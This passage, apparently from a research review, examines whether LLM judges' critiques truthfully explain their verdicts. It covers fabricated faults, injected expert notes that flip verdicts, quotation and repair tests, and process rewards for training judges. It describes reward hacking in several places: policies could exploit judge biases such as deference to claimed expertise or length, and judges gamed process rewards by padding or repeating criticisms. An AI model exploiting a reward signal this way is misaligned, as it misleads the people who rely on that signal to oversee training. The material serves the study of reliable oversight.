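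However, an incomplete critique can be as unhelpful to someone auditing a reward as an unfaithful one, as with the judge that looks for faults only in the shorter answer. If a judge favours apparent experts, a policy could earn higher rewards by opening its answers with "As a physician", and the auditor wouldn't learn of this from the critiques. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a cue doesn't show that the stated reasons had no effect on the verdict. But a rationale that repeatedly omits a factor that changes the verdict is a poor guide to what the judge rewards, even if everything in it is true.

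They also warn against training models just to mention planted hints. The ethnicity results support that warning, since a judge can mention a label that doesn't affect its verdicts. A developer who rewarded mentions would probably get more of them without learning more about the judge.

### Judges that reason and investigate

The acknowledgment rates above come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Reasoning before the answer seems to make verdicts somewhat more stable. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), turning on a model's thinking mode raised the consistency of its verdicts against a bias towards long responses from about 74 to 83. But judges are still easy to sway with explanations. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges on answers they had called "definitely incorrect". The judges accepted 36% to 39% of these answers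 when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the explanation had no real content.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment on recent models that is closest to the cue studies. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, and could run code, query databases and inspect files to check. The experimenters added a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite of the judge's usual verdict. They took the majority of three verdicts with the note and of three without it, which reduces the chance of mistaking random variation for an effect.

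The false note reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset. In one database task, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had moved successfully and passed the agent. With the note in the prompt, it confirmed the same 200 rows but failed the agent. Its mistake was following the note after finding conclusive evidence against it. Judges should still give an expert's verdict some weight because, unlike an author label, it is real evidence. When Sonnet's usual verdict was wrong, the opposing note corrected it 30% of the time.

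Plain labels may have less influence on a current judge. When the experimenters asked Sonnet to mark which kinds of error a failed run contained, a note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a meaningless note of equal length. Confident claims had much more effect. The labels in the earlier studies also named a source and made no claim about quality, yet they changed many verdicts. This difference may be due to the tasks rather than the newer model, since a label can more easily influence a choice between two similar stories than a check of a failed run.

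Brown and colleagues also examined how the judges came to change their verdicts. Three language-model graders, including Opus 4.7 itself, compared each run with and without the note and assigned the failure to one of three categories. In "over-trust", the judge investigated as usual, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it to match the note. In "hallucination", it invented evidence or a requirement to support the note. In "under-investigation", it stopped at the first sign that the note was right. Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's, while the two open models' failures were spread across all three categories.

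These categories don't measure how often rationales acknowledge the note, because a judge can reverse its conclusion with or without crediting the expert. They do affect what a reader can detect. After over-trust, the judge's full record contains a correct finding followed by a verdict that contradicts it, so a careful reader can see that something went wrong even if the final rationale never mentions the note. Someone who sees only the final rationale may miss it. After hallucination, the invented evidence makes the verdict look justified, so the reader has to check that evidence against the agent's work.

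## Are the faults a critique names real, and did they count against the response?

Checking a critique against the response shows whether the faults it names are there. It doesn't show whether those faults lowered the verdict, because a judge can point out a genuine mistake and give it no weight. There are four possibilities for each named fault:

| | The fault lowered the verdict | The fault did not lower the verdict |
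|---|---|---|
| The response contains the fault | The complaint is true and gives a reason for the verdict | The complaint is true but idle |
| The critique fabricated the fault | The complaint is false but gives a reason for the verdict | The complaint is false and idle |

A critique can name a false fault that lowered the score alongside a real one that had no effect on it. Suppose a judge scores a new version of Response A, the answer that explains the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis. This version correctly gives the tilt as 23.4 degrees but wrongly says that summer in Australia starts in June. The judge gives it 4 out of 10 and names two faults, the error about Australia and a tilt of "32.4 degrees", which the response never stated. When an experimenter writes the tilt out in words, the judge no longer misreads it and the score rises to 8. Correcting the sentence about Australia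 as well leaves the score at 8.

An auditor who compared the original critique with the response would reject the complaint about the tilt and keep the one about Australia, which had no effect on the reward. The policy would still lose reward for the correct tilt figure and have no incentive to learn when Australia has its summer.

### Invented bugs in OpenAI's critic

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to find faults in code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT read a question and an answer and wrote comments, each attached to a passage quoted from the answer. It gave no verdict, so the study is evidence only about whether the faults were real, not whether they counted against the answer.

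To produce answers with known faults for training, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. They could try a critic on the altered code, and the researchers asked them to insert bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then rated several critiques of that code from 1 to 7 on questions including whether the critique caught the inserted bug, contained at least one nitpick, or contained at least one "fake problem". The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall ratings and trained the critic to get high scores from it. An invented bug therefore counted against the critic only if a contractor recognized it as invented.

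On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of other contractors in 63% of comparisons. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised nitpicks much more often than people did, and ChatGPT with only a prompt did so even more often. McAleese and colleagues call CriticGPT's rate "still quite high".

One of their samples shows why such rates depend on how raters judge borderline criticisms. The code was supposed to open files only inside a directory called /safedir, and it checked that each path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a directory with a similar name would also pass. It then complained that the code opened files in read mode only, and warned of vulnerabilities. The code did open files in read mode, but that isn't a security problem. Contractors agreed less about questions such as whether a critique contained nitpicks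 than about whether it caught a known bug.

Longer critiques caught more bugs and also contained more invented ones. The increase in invented bugs is partly because contractors were asked whether a critique had at least one fake problem. If every comment had an independent 10% chance of being fake, 19% of critiques with two comments would contain a fake, 34% of those with four and 52% of those with seven. A critic that writes more would look less reliable even if each of its comments was just as trustworthy. Fabrication rates for different judges are therefore hard to compare unless researchers count individual faults.

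McAleese and colleagues built a way to adjust this trade-off. They repeatedly forced the critic to quote another passage and comment on it, produced 28 candidate critiques per answer, and picked the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

A larger λ selects longer critiques, which catch more real problems but also contain more spurious ones. The researchers didn't know which value would be best for training ChatGPT, because testing each one would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

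In another test, contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft and could delete, edit or add comments. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often reworded comments or added their own. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those contractors wrote unaided. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code, yet they seem to have missed some of the critic's false or trivial complaints.

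On competition problems, critiques from an early version of the critic didn't significantly help contractors decide which of two solutions passed the tests. The contractors had 20 minutes and couldn't run the code. The researchers suspect the critic was too weak for these problems, because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to find each pair of solutions but sampled the critic only once per solution.

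### Faults named in correct answers

If a program has proved that an answer is correct, any error a critic finds in it must be made up. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 check solutions to puzzles that a program can also check. In graph colouring, the solver assigns colours to the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. Its critiques cited links that didn't exist and misstated the colours of points, and when a colouring did break the rule, they often missed the link that broke it.

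In Blocksworld planning problems, the solver lists actions that move blocks into a required arrangement, and each action has preconditions that must hold before it can happen. GPT-4 rejected 24 of 155 correct plans, and 100 of 103 when the problems were disguised to hide their connection to blocks. In both versions, its critiques made false claims about whether the preconditions held.

The third puzzle asks the solver to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. When given only correct expressions, GPT-4 computed the value as 24 for 81.6% of them but called just 79.1% correct. So it rejected at least 2.5% of the expressions after computing the right value. In these cases it named no fault, real or fabricated, and a reader can see that the stated finding didn't produce the verdict.

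*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a wider study from the same year, suggests that critics leave out faults more often than they make them up. People sorted the failures in critiques from 35 models on nine tasks, including translation, summarization, mathematics and code. Two of the categories involve fabrication, where the critique treats correct content as wrong or contains errors of its own. When models critiqued a single response, the most frequent failures were overlooking errors and giving poor suggestions, or none, for fixing them. Models also did worse on mathematics and code, where critiques had an average quality score of 3.2 out of 10, compared with 4.9 on the other tasks. A judge may mark a response down for a fault it doesn't mention, so checking the named faults can't uncover every reason for a verdict.

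GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current judges. There seems to be no published count of fabricated faults for judges released in 2025 or 2026, although one may exist that uses a different term. The judges that Brown and colleagues tested in 2026 sometimes invented evidence to support a false expert note, so fabrication hasn't disappeared. That study doesn't show how common it is in ordinary judging.

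The closest recent figure is for false alarms. *ProofPatch* (2026) had a language model judge whether statements in Lean, a formal language for mathematics that a program can check, matched the meaning of the ordinary-language originals. On graduate-level mathematics, the judge flagged 78 of 143 statements as wrong, but only 40 were. On the largest group of statements, about 90% of its 799 flags were right. If the judge gave a specific reason for each of the 38 false flags, the reason was either fabricated or too minor to matter. But these figures are for flags, not reasons, so some of the 40 correct flags might also have rested on an imaginary fault.

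Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, make the same point about research on overseeing AI systems. Most studies check whether a judge was right to reject a solution, and few check whether it found the actual error. For such checks, they compiled five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts have either confirmed each solution as correct or marked its specific errors. A researcher could run a judge on the confirmed solutions, where any serious error it named would probably be fabricated, and compare its criticisms of the flawed solutions with the experts' notes.

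Some complaints that don't match the notes would be real, because human reviewers miss things. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it named a problem, another contractor read the critique and reviewed the answer, and 24% of the time agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may come from critiques persuading reviewers of faults that weren't there. Someone would therefore have to check each unmatched complaint before counting it as fabricated.

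### Checking complaints with quotations

A program can catch the crudest fabrications if the judge has to quote the passage it objects to. Researchers have worked out detailed rules for this in automated fact-checking and in answers to clinical questions, and the same method would work for critiques:

1. The judge names a fault and quotes the passage that contains it.
2. A program searches the response for the quotation and discards the complaint if it isn't there.
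3. A person, program or second model checks whether the quotation supports the complaint.
4. The judge gives its verdict using only the complaints that remain.

For the second step, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives an exact rule. The program converts curly quotation marks and typographic dashes to plain ones and collapses extra spaces. It then accepts a quotation only if the cited passage contains it as one unbroken string of at least two words and eight characters. Code applies the rule after the model has answered, so the model can't override it.

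In the seasons example, the judge would have to quote "32.4 degrees". The response contains "23.4 degrees", so the program would discard the complaint. The minimum length stops a judge from quoting a common word that would match almost any text, but it also requires a judge reporting a misspelled word to quote a neighbouring word too.

The third step is harder to automate. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a language model has to judge whether a quotation from a medical guideline supports a claim from a clinical answer, using only the quotation as evidence. If the quotation doesn't fully support the claim, the model decides whether the claim overstates the quotation or adds something it doesn't mention. If the model can't choose between two ratings, it gives the less favourable one. This distinction would have helped with CriticGPT's complaint about read mode. The complaint passes the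 search because the quoted line of code is there, but nothing in that line supports the added warning about vulnerabilities.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* has a stricter rule for contradictions. The model must copy the part of the claim that it considers false and quote a source that states an incompatible fact. A judge could do the same wherever it has something to compare the response with, such as the article behind a summary. In graph colouring, the judge would have to quote each link from the description of the network, and a program would reject any link that isn't there.

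A program can also require the verdict to agree with the evidence. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) accepts a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if the judge itself has marked at least one passage as pointing that way, with a confidence of 0.6 or higher. If the verdict fails a rule like this, the program replaces it with "not enough information". A similar program for a judge of responses could reject a low score unless at least one complaint had survived the earlier checks. This would guarantee that the score has some support, but a judge biased against short answers could still search a short answer for a real fault to quote.

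The judge has to score the response after the program deletes false complaints, preferably without seeing them. If the program deleted them only after the verdict, the critique would look cleaner, but the score would still include any points lost to those complaints. In the seasons example, the Australian summer would be the only fault left in the critique to explain a score of 4.

### What quotation checks miss

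A critique can quote a response accurately and still make a false complaint about it. For example, the judge might correctly quote "23.4 degrees" but insist that the true figure is 32. CriticEval classifies treating correct content as wrong as a type of fabrication. Searching the response for the quotation does not catch this error.

A critic who complains about an omission has no passage to quote. If the complaint is that Response A never mentions the Southern Hemisphere, a program can search for those words, but the response may discuss Australia and Chile without using the term. Other faults involve several passages, such as a contradiction between the first paragraph and the last, or a bug that depends on widely separated lines of code. McAleese and colleagues say they didn't study bugs of this kind.

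Quotations can also mislead by leaving out context. A response might say, "Many people wrongly believe that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun." A judge that quoted only the last part could accuse the response of the mistake it was correcting, and the quotation would match exactly. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* requires a model to confirm that it has checked the context, but the model could be wrong about that as well. A second model checking the first may share its misconceptions, especially if both models come from the same developer.

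Even a perfect check would only sort complaints into the table's two rows, real and fabricated. Finding out whether a complaint counted against the response, which the columns show, requires an experiment on the verdict.

### Repairing the fault and scoring again

In a repair test, the experimenter fixes the fault in the response, leaves everything else as it was and asks for a new verdict. If s is the score, the effect of the fault is:

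Δ = s(repaired response) − s(original response)

A clearly positive Δ means the fault had lowered the score. Unlike an edit test, the repair test changes the response, and the judge writes a new critique. It therefore checks whether the verdict depends on the fault, regardless of whether the judge's writing influenced the verdict. It works on judges that write their reasons after the verdict, and even on reward models that write nothing. It also avoids the edit test's conflict between following a critique and resisting a false one, because the repair actually improves the response.

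An experimenter can't repair a fabricated fault, because the response doesn't contain it. If the judge misread something, the experimenter can reword the passage without changing its meaning, as in the example where the tilt appeared in words. Otherwise, the experimenter can run an edit test by deleting the complaint from the critique and having the judge continue from there.

Fixing an unclear explanation often makes it longer, and a judge that favours long answers will then raise its score even if the added clarity had no effect. A second version of the response that adds the same amount of text but keeps the fault would show how much of the increase came from length. Judges that sample their scores also need several runs for each version, as in an edit test.

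One fault can also hide the effect of another. In this invented example, either of two serious faults is enough to earn a low score:

| Version of the response | Score |
|---|---|
| Both faults present | 3 |
| Only the first repaired | 3 |
| Only the second repaired | 3 |
| Both repaired | 8 |

Repairing each fault separately would suggest that neither mattered, although together they lowered the score by five points. This is why the experimenter in the seasons example corrected the sentence about Australia after dealing with the tilt. Testing every combination of repairs solves the problem, but five faults require 32 versions of the response.

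Evidence of real faults that had no effect on a verdict is scarce. The closest is Xu's finding that fact-checking judges sometimes ruled against evidence they had listed themselves. Among cases where they wrongly picked a side, the two open-weight judges did this in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37, less often than the two commercial judges. Xu counted an item as opposing evidence if the judge listed it that way, with no independent check. Removing the item from the evidence and asking the judge again would show whether it affected the verdict.

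### RewardExplainer

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a form of the repair test on scalar reward models in *RewardExplainer*. They train a separate language model, the explainer, to suggest reasons for the scores. Given a question, two responses and which one the reward model scored higher, the explainer names behaviours that might account for the difference, such as "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process."

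Each suggested behaviour m then goes through two tests. In the first, called ADD, a language model rewrites the lower-scoring response L to include the behaviour. In the second, called REMOVE, it rewrites the higher-scoring response H without it. The reward model r scores the new versions, and the suggestion passes if:

ADD: r(L with m) − r(L) > 0

REMOVE: r(H without m) − r(H) < 0

For a critique, ADD repairs the weaker response and REMOVE introduces the fault into the stronger one. A suggestion that passes both tests counts as a BOTH success. As a kind of quotation check before any rewriting, a language model has to find short phrases in the responses that show the behaviour, and the researchers discard suggestions that don't distinguish the two responses.

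He et al. first trained the explainer to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. They then trained it further with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes a model more likely to write text like the preferred examples and less likely to write text like the rejected ones. The preferred examples were explanations that had passed both tests. The table shows, for three reward models, the share of explanations that passed both tests on 300 new response pairs, with three explanations per pair.

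| Source of the explanations | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with a fixed list of attributes | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| Explainer (Qwen3-4B) after imitation only | 32% | 27% | 38% |
| Explainer (Qwen3-4B) after further training | 48% | 41% | 43% |

GPT-4o can write a convincing explanation of why one response is better than another, but nearly two-thirds of its explanations failed at least one test. Training on the test results helped with all three reward models, but more than half of the explanations still failed.

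Even the passes are weaker evidence than they seem, because a change of any size in the right direction counts. If rewriting moved the reward up or down at random, about half of the explanations would pass ADD and a quarter would pass both tests. GPT-4o's rates aren't far above that. This comparison may be unfair to the explainers, since the rates seem to include explanations that failed the initial check, which would put the chance level below a quarter. He and colleagues compared the editing quality of their rewrites with that of random edits, and theirs did much better. Comparing the effects on the reward too would show how many passes are due to chance.

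The published examples also show how hard it is to change only one thing in a response. For the question "Why are waves always on land?", the explainer's hypothesis was that the reward model gives higher rewards to responses that ask which kind of wave the user means. Adding such a question to the weaker response raised its reward from −4.156 to −1.688. But the new question replaced an irrelevant one about waves on the moon, and deleting that one could also have raised the reward. Removing the request for clarification from the stronger response lowered its reward only from 4.625 to 4.312. In another example, the rewriting model was supposed to put the direct answer first in a confused response about whether cattle can fly. It added "No—cattle cannot fly", which also made the response more accurate. Two language models gave the rewrites average scores above 9 out of 10 for making minimal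 changes, but one of them had also done the rewriting.

An explanation can predict the reward model's preference without identifying its cause. He et al. gave another language model a single explanation and both responses, and asked which response the explanation favoured. With explanations from the fully trained Qwen3-4B explainer, 92% of the time it picked the response that FsfairX had scored higher, although only 48% of those explanations passed both tests. Most of the behaviours were real differences between the responses, but changing them often failed to move the reward as expected. A judge's critique can likewise name real faults in the losing response that had little to do with why it lost.

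In another example, a user asked for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. One response worked through several steps and got 24, and the other just gave 4. RM-Mistral scored the first higher. Adding steps to the short answer raised its reward by 1.312, and removing them from the long one lowered its reward by 3.586. RM-Mistral evidently rewards visible working even when the result is wrong. A useful next test would be to correct the arithmetic while keeping the steps. If the reward hardly changed, the wrong answer would be a real fault that barely counted against the response.

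He and colleagues also used the explanations to change the reward models. On pairs where the reward model disagreed with human preferences, they looked for behaviours that passed both tests and found habits such as padding and needlessly formal language. They then added these habits to the worse responses in other pairs and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better ones. On RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to responses that exploit a reward model's weaknesses, FsfairX improved from 70.2 to 77.8, compared with 74.8 after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The advantage over ordinary data was 2.5 points for RM-Mistral and 0.4 for Skywork. This is modest evidence that the explanations identified something the reward models were using, at least for FsfairX and RM-Mistral.

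### Repairing translations

RewardExplainer's reasons come from a separate model, but we could test a judge's own complaints the same way. *MQM-APE* (2024) does something similar for machine translation. It has a language model mark the errors in a translation, edit the translation to fix them, and compare the edited version with the original. If a correction doesn't improve the translation, the method drops that error from the list. The paper reports better evaluations and better error lists across several models and language pairs, using about twice as many tokens.

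This comparison tests whether fixing an error improves the translation. Unlike the repair test above, it doesn't test whether the error lowered the evaluator's original score. It can filter out invented and trivial errors, but it would keep an important error that the evaluator had ignored when scoring. The same model also finds the errors, corrects them and judges the corrections. If it misidentifies a correct word as a mistranslation, it may replace the word and then rate its own replacement higher. Even after filtering, the mix of errors differs from the one human evaluators find.

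### Combining the tests

To fill in all four cells of the table, an experimenter could check each named fault against the response, repair the real faults, and delete complaints about the fabricated ones before having the judge score again. No published study of judges seems to do all of this. Separate tests on different samples of critiques wouldn't be enough. Suppose that 85% of a judge's named faults are real in one study, and 70% affected the score in another. The share that were both real and influential could be anywhere from 55% to 70%, depending on how often the fabricated faults counted. In the worst case for the policy, every fabricated fault lowers the score, so 15% of the complaints are false and reduce its reward.

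## Does training on correct verdicts produce sound critiques?

Developers typically train generative reward models on outcomes only, ignoring the critique. This works well for mathematics, where a model seldom reaches the right number through bad reasoning. A judge that compares two responses, however, has only two possible answers, so it can often be right without finding anything wrong with the response it rejects.

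### Why a lucky guess earns full reward

Suppose that a judge finds the true flaw in the worse response in 40% of comparisons and always picks the right winner when it does. In the other 60% it guesses, with some help from surface features such as length, and is right 60% of the time. Its accuracy is:

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.76

Lucky guesses account for 0.36 of this 0.76, so 47% of the judge's correct verdicts come with a bad critique. More generally, if the judge finds the flaw with probability k and otherwise guesses right with probability g:

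share of correct verdicts with a bad critique = (1 − k)g / (k + (1 − k)g)

Mathematics problems with open answers are much harder to get right by guessing. A model that solves 40% of them and has a 1% chance of guessing each of the others gets 40.6% right, and only about 1.5% of its correct answers are guesses. Zongqi Wang and colleagues, whose paper supplied the earlier French Revolution example, point out that developers often remove true-or-false and multiple-choice questions from mathematics training data or rewrite them as fill-in-the-blank. They see no equivalent remedy for a choice between two responses.

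Developers often train judges with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The judge writes several judgments of the same pair, a program gives each one a reward, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes every token of a judgment with a positive advantage more likely, including the tokens of its critique. Suppose the judge writes eight judgments of one pair. It finds the true flaw in three, guesses the correct verdict without finding the flaw in three, and guesses wrong in two. With a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the six correct judgments each have an advantage of +0.58 and the two wrong ones −1.73. So the three critiques that missed the flaw get as much reinforcement as the three that found it.

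Sun and colleagues put this in general form. Let π(r, v | ξ) be the probability that the judge writes rationale r and verdict v when it sees the pair ξ, and let v* be the correct verdict. The expected reward is:

Σᵣ π(r, v* | ξ) = π(v* | ξ)

The sum covers every rationale the judge could write, so the reward depends only on the total probability of the correct verdict. Two judges can receive the same reward even if one always gives sound reasons and the other never does.

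Outcome-only training still favours sound critiques a little, because a judge that finds the flaw is right more often. In the example, finding the flaw earns an average reward of 1 and guessing earns 0.6. But if the longer response wins in 90% of the training pairs, a judge that always picks the longer response earns 0.9, and learning to find flaws can add only 0.1. Training therefore gives less incentive for sound critiques when a shortcut such as length predicts most of the verdicts.

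### How often correct verdicts come with flawed critiques

Zongqi Wang and colleagues measured the problem on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human experts compared pairs of responses and wrote down their reasons. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the key arguments from the human's critique and the judge's, keeping only reasons strong enough to decide the comparison by themselves. Two arguments match if they make the same point about the same response. Precision is the share of the judge's arguments that match the human's, and recall is the share of the human's arguments that the judge found. The F1 score combines them:

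F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A critique counts as sound if its F1 is above 0.5. If the human gave two key arguments and the judge gave three, only one of which matches, the F1 is 0.4 and the critique counts as flawed.

The measure can count a critique as flawed even when it finds the decisive fault. When the human names a fatal error, the model is instructed to count that error as the only reference argument. If a judge names the same error and adds two other key arguments, its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.5 and its critique counts as flawed. "Flawed" here means only that the critique did not match the human's closely enough.

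The rates are shares of correct verdicts, not of all judgments, as *EnGRICH* states explicitly when it reuses the measure. The first two columns of numbers below come from Zongqi Wang and colleagues, and the other two are calculated from the first two.

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Correct verdicts with a flawed critique | Same cases as a share of all judgments | Accuracy when the critique was flawed |
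|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 26% | 21% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 34% | 27% | 58% |
| RM-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 65% | 44% | 29% | 45% |

Zongqi Wang and colleagues say in their introduction that 20–30% of correct verdicts come with flawed critiques, but two of the three rates they give are above 30%. All three would fall within 20–30% if calculated as shares of all judgments, so they may have used the wrong denominator for that range.

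The last column assumes that every wrong verdict came with a flawed critique, which was nearly true in their data. On this estimate, judges that missed the human's main reasons were right about half the time, as they would be if they were guessing. However, the pairs on which a judge misses the human's reasons are probably harder than the rest. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid solutions were extremely rare for every model.

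To check the measure, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand. When Gemini compared each critique with a human's, its judgments matched their labels on 45. GPT-5 mini, which they chose for training because it costs less, matched on 42, though with so few critiques its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 73% to 93%. When the models had to judge whether a critique was correct without seeing a human's, Gemini matched the labels on only 36, GPT-5 mini on 24 and GPT-4o mini on 13. A developer who wants to reward good critiques therefore can't rely on models of that generation to identify them without a human critique for comparison.

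### Adding a process reward

Zongqi Wang and colleagues used the same comparison with human critiques as a process reward. The judge's total reward R is:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 + λ × P if the verdict is right

P is 1 if the critique's F1 is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the critique counts. The critique adds to the reward only if the verdict is correct. When the researchers removed this condition, the judge's critiques stopped improving late in training or got worse.

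This method needs a human critique for every pair, but only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had one. For the rest, the researchers trained MetaRM, a copy of the judge with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a number. MetaRM takes the question, both responses and the judge's critique as input, and learns from the pairs with human critiques to predict the total reward R. On the other pairs, a correct verdict gets a reward of 1 plus any amount by which MetaRM's prediction exceeds 1. The judge's critiques change during training, so the researchers updated MetaRM at every step. Its accuracy declined when they didn't.

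On more than three-quarters of the pairs, a scalar reward model that gives no reasons determines whether the judge's reasons are good, which is odd if the goal is readable rewards.

The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for a judge trained on the same data without the process reward. The published average for the first judge is 64.8%, but its seven scores in the paper's table average 63.4%. Its larger advantage over earlier judges such as RM-R1, which averaged 57.6%, partly reflects different training data.

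The critiques seem to have improved more than the verdicts. The researchers gave each judge's critiques to Gemini 2.5 Pro and told it to revise answers using only those critiques. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, the revised programs were correct 87.2% of the time with critiques from the new judge and 82.3% with critiques from the outcome-only judge. The new judge's critiques also used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the outcome-only judge. The new judge wrote "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, while the outcome-only judge relied on words such as "comprehensive" and "clear".

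They then trained two policies for 100 steps, one with each judge. Four other language models compared the policies' answers and preferred the one trained with the new judge 52% of the time and the other 39%, with the rest ties. The policy trained with the new judge also gave shorter answers, so a preference for long answers can't explain the result.

Judges learned to exploit the process reward as well. When the reward measured only recall, the judge wrote as many criticisms as it could, since each might match one of the human's. When the reward was F1, the judge kept repeating the same criticism after long training, so the researchers changed the instructions to give repetitive critiques a score of zero.

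### Matching reasons one by one

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Binghai Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to turn human experts' comments on 1,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons into a checklist of three to seven separate faults for each comparison, dropping vague remarks and duplicates. Each judge lists five reasons before its verdict, and a language model scores how fully each reason covers each checklist item, from 0 to 1. One reason can match only one item, so that a broad remark such as "Response B follows the instructions better" can't earn credit for several.

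Rationale consistency is the average share of the checklist that the judge recovers:

RC = (1/N) Σₖ Sₖ / |Hₖ|

Here N is the number of comparisons, |Hₖ| is the number of items on the human checklist for comparison k, and Sₖ is the highest total score of any one-to-one matching. If a judge fully covers one of four items, scores 0.5 on another and misses two, its score for that comparison is 1.5/4, or 0.375.

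In one of their examples, a user wants advertisements, each under 100 characters, that tell people to play a game called Tips in advance to relieve stress. Human experts preferred Response B, and so did both OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini. The checklist had four items:

- Response A never names the game.
- Response A uses hashtags.
- Response A goes over the character limit.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

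OpenAI's o3 covered three of these, while o3-mini covered none. Instead, o3-mini praised Response B for its emoji, clear labels and "Under 100 Characters" heading, without checking whether the advertisements were that short.

Across the whole set, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested reached a consistency of only about 0.4, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many items a human would recover. The checklists in the published examples merge the comments of three experts who gave partly different reasons, so one careful expert would miss some items too. The scores depend little on which model does the matching. Scores were almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.983) when a Qwen model and DeepSeek-R1 each did the matching.

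The researchers call a right verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model hiding its goals during training, which they did not measure.

Rationale consistency measures recall, so a judge that recovers three items and fills its other two places with invented faults scores as high as one that fills them with true but minor remarks.

### The multiplied reward

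For training, Binghai Wang and colleagues replaced recall with average precision, which gives more credit for matches near the top of the judge's list. For each match, they calculate the share of reasons up to and including that position that match, then add these shares and divide by the number of checklist items. With four items and matches in positions 1, 2 and 3, the score is (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. With the same three matches in positions 2, 3 and 5, it is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/5)/4 = 0.44. Reasons listed after the last match do not lower the score, so the judge can still add a fabricated fault at the end without penalty.

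They then multiply this score by the outcome reward, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

R = average precision × outcome reward

The difference from Zongqi Wang and colleagues' reward is large for lucky guesses. The table shows the advantage of each kind of judgment in the earlier invented group of eight under three rewards. It assumes that λ is 1, that the three judgments that found the flaw have the same average precision, and that the others have an average precision of 0.

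| Judgment | Number | Outcome only | 1 + λ × P | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the flaw, right verdict | 3 | +0.58 | +1.12 | +1.29 |
| Misses the flaw, right verdict | 3 | +0.58 | −0.16 | −0.77 |
| Misses the flaw, wrong verdict | 2 | −1.73 | −1.44 | −0.77 |

Adding the process reward makes lucky guesses slightly less likely, but in this group only if λ is above 2/3. Multiplying by it gives a lucky guess the same reward as a wrong verdict, so the judge has no incentive to choose correctly when it can't name any of the human's reasons. That seems a risky way to train a judge, though such cases may be rare enough in practice for this not to matter much.

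The multiplied reward also improved accuracy. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors and resist attractive style, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge scored 83.6% with outcome-only training and 86.7% with the multiplied reward, and a 30-billion-parameter one scored 84.9% and 87.1%. On JudgeBench, the smaller judge improved from 70.0% to 79.1% and the larger from 75.7% to 82.0%. Policies trained with the new judge also did better on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests, than those trained with the outcome-only judge. They scored 69.1 against 62.0 on creative writing and 21.2 against 19.1 on hard prompts, though the confidence intervals for hard prompts overlap.

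### What outcome-only training does to critiques

Binghai Wang and colleagues also measured rationale consistency before and after training, on HelpSteer3 and on a separate set of 207 creative-writing comparisons.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| After outcome-only training | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| After training with the multiplied reward | 0.372 | 0.253 |

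Outcome-only training made the judge's reasons less like the experts', while the multiplied reward made them more like the experts' on data similar to its training data. On creative writing, the multiplied reward mostly just prevented the decline, since its result of 0.253 is barely above the starting point.

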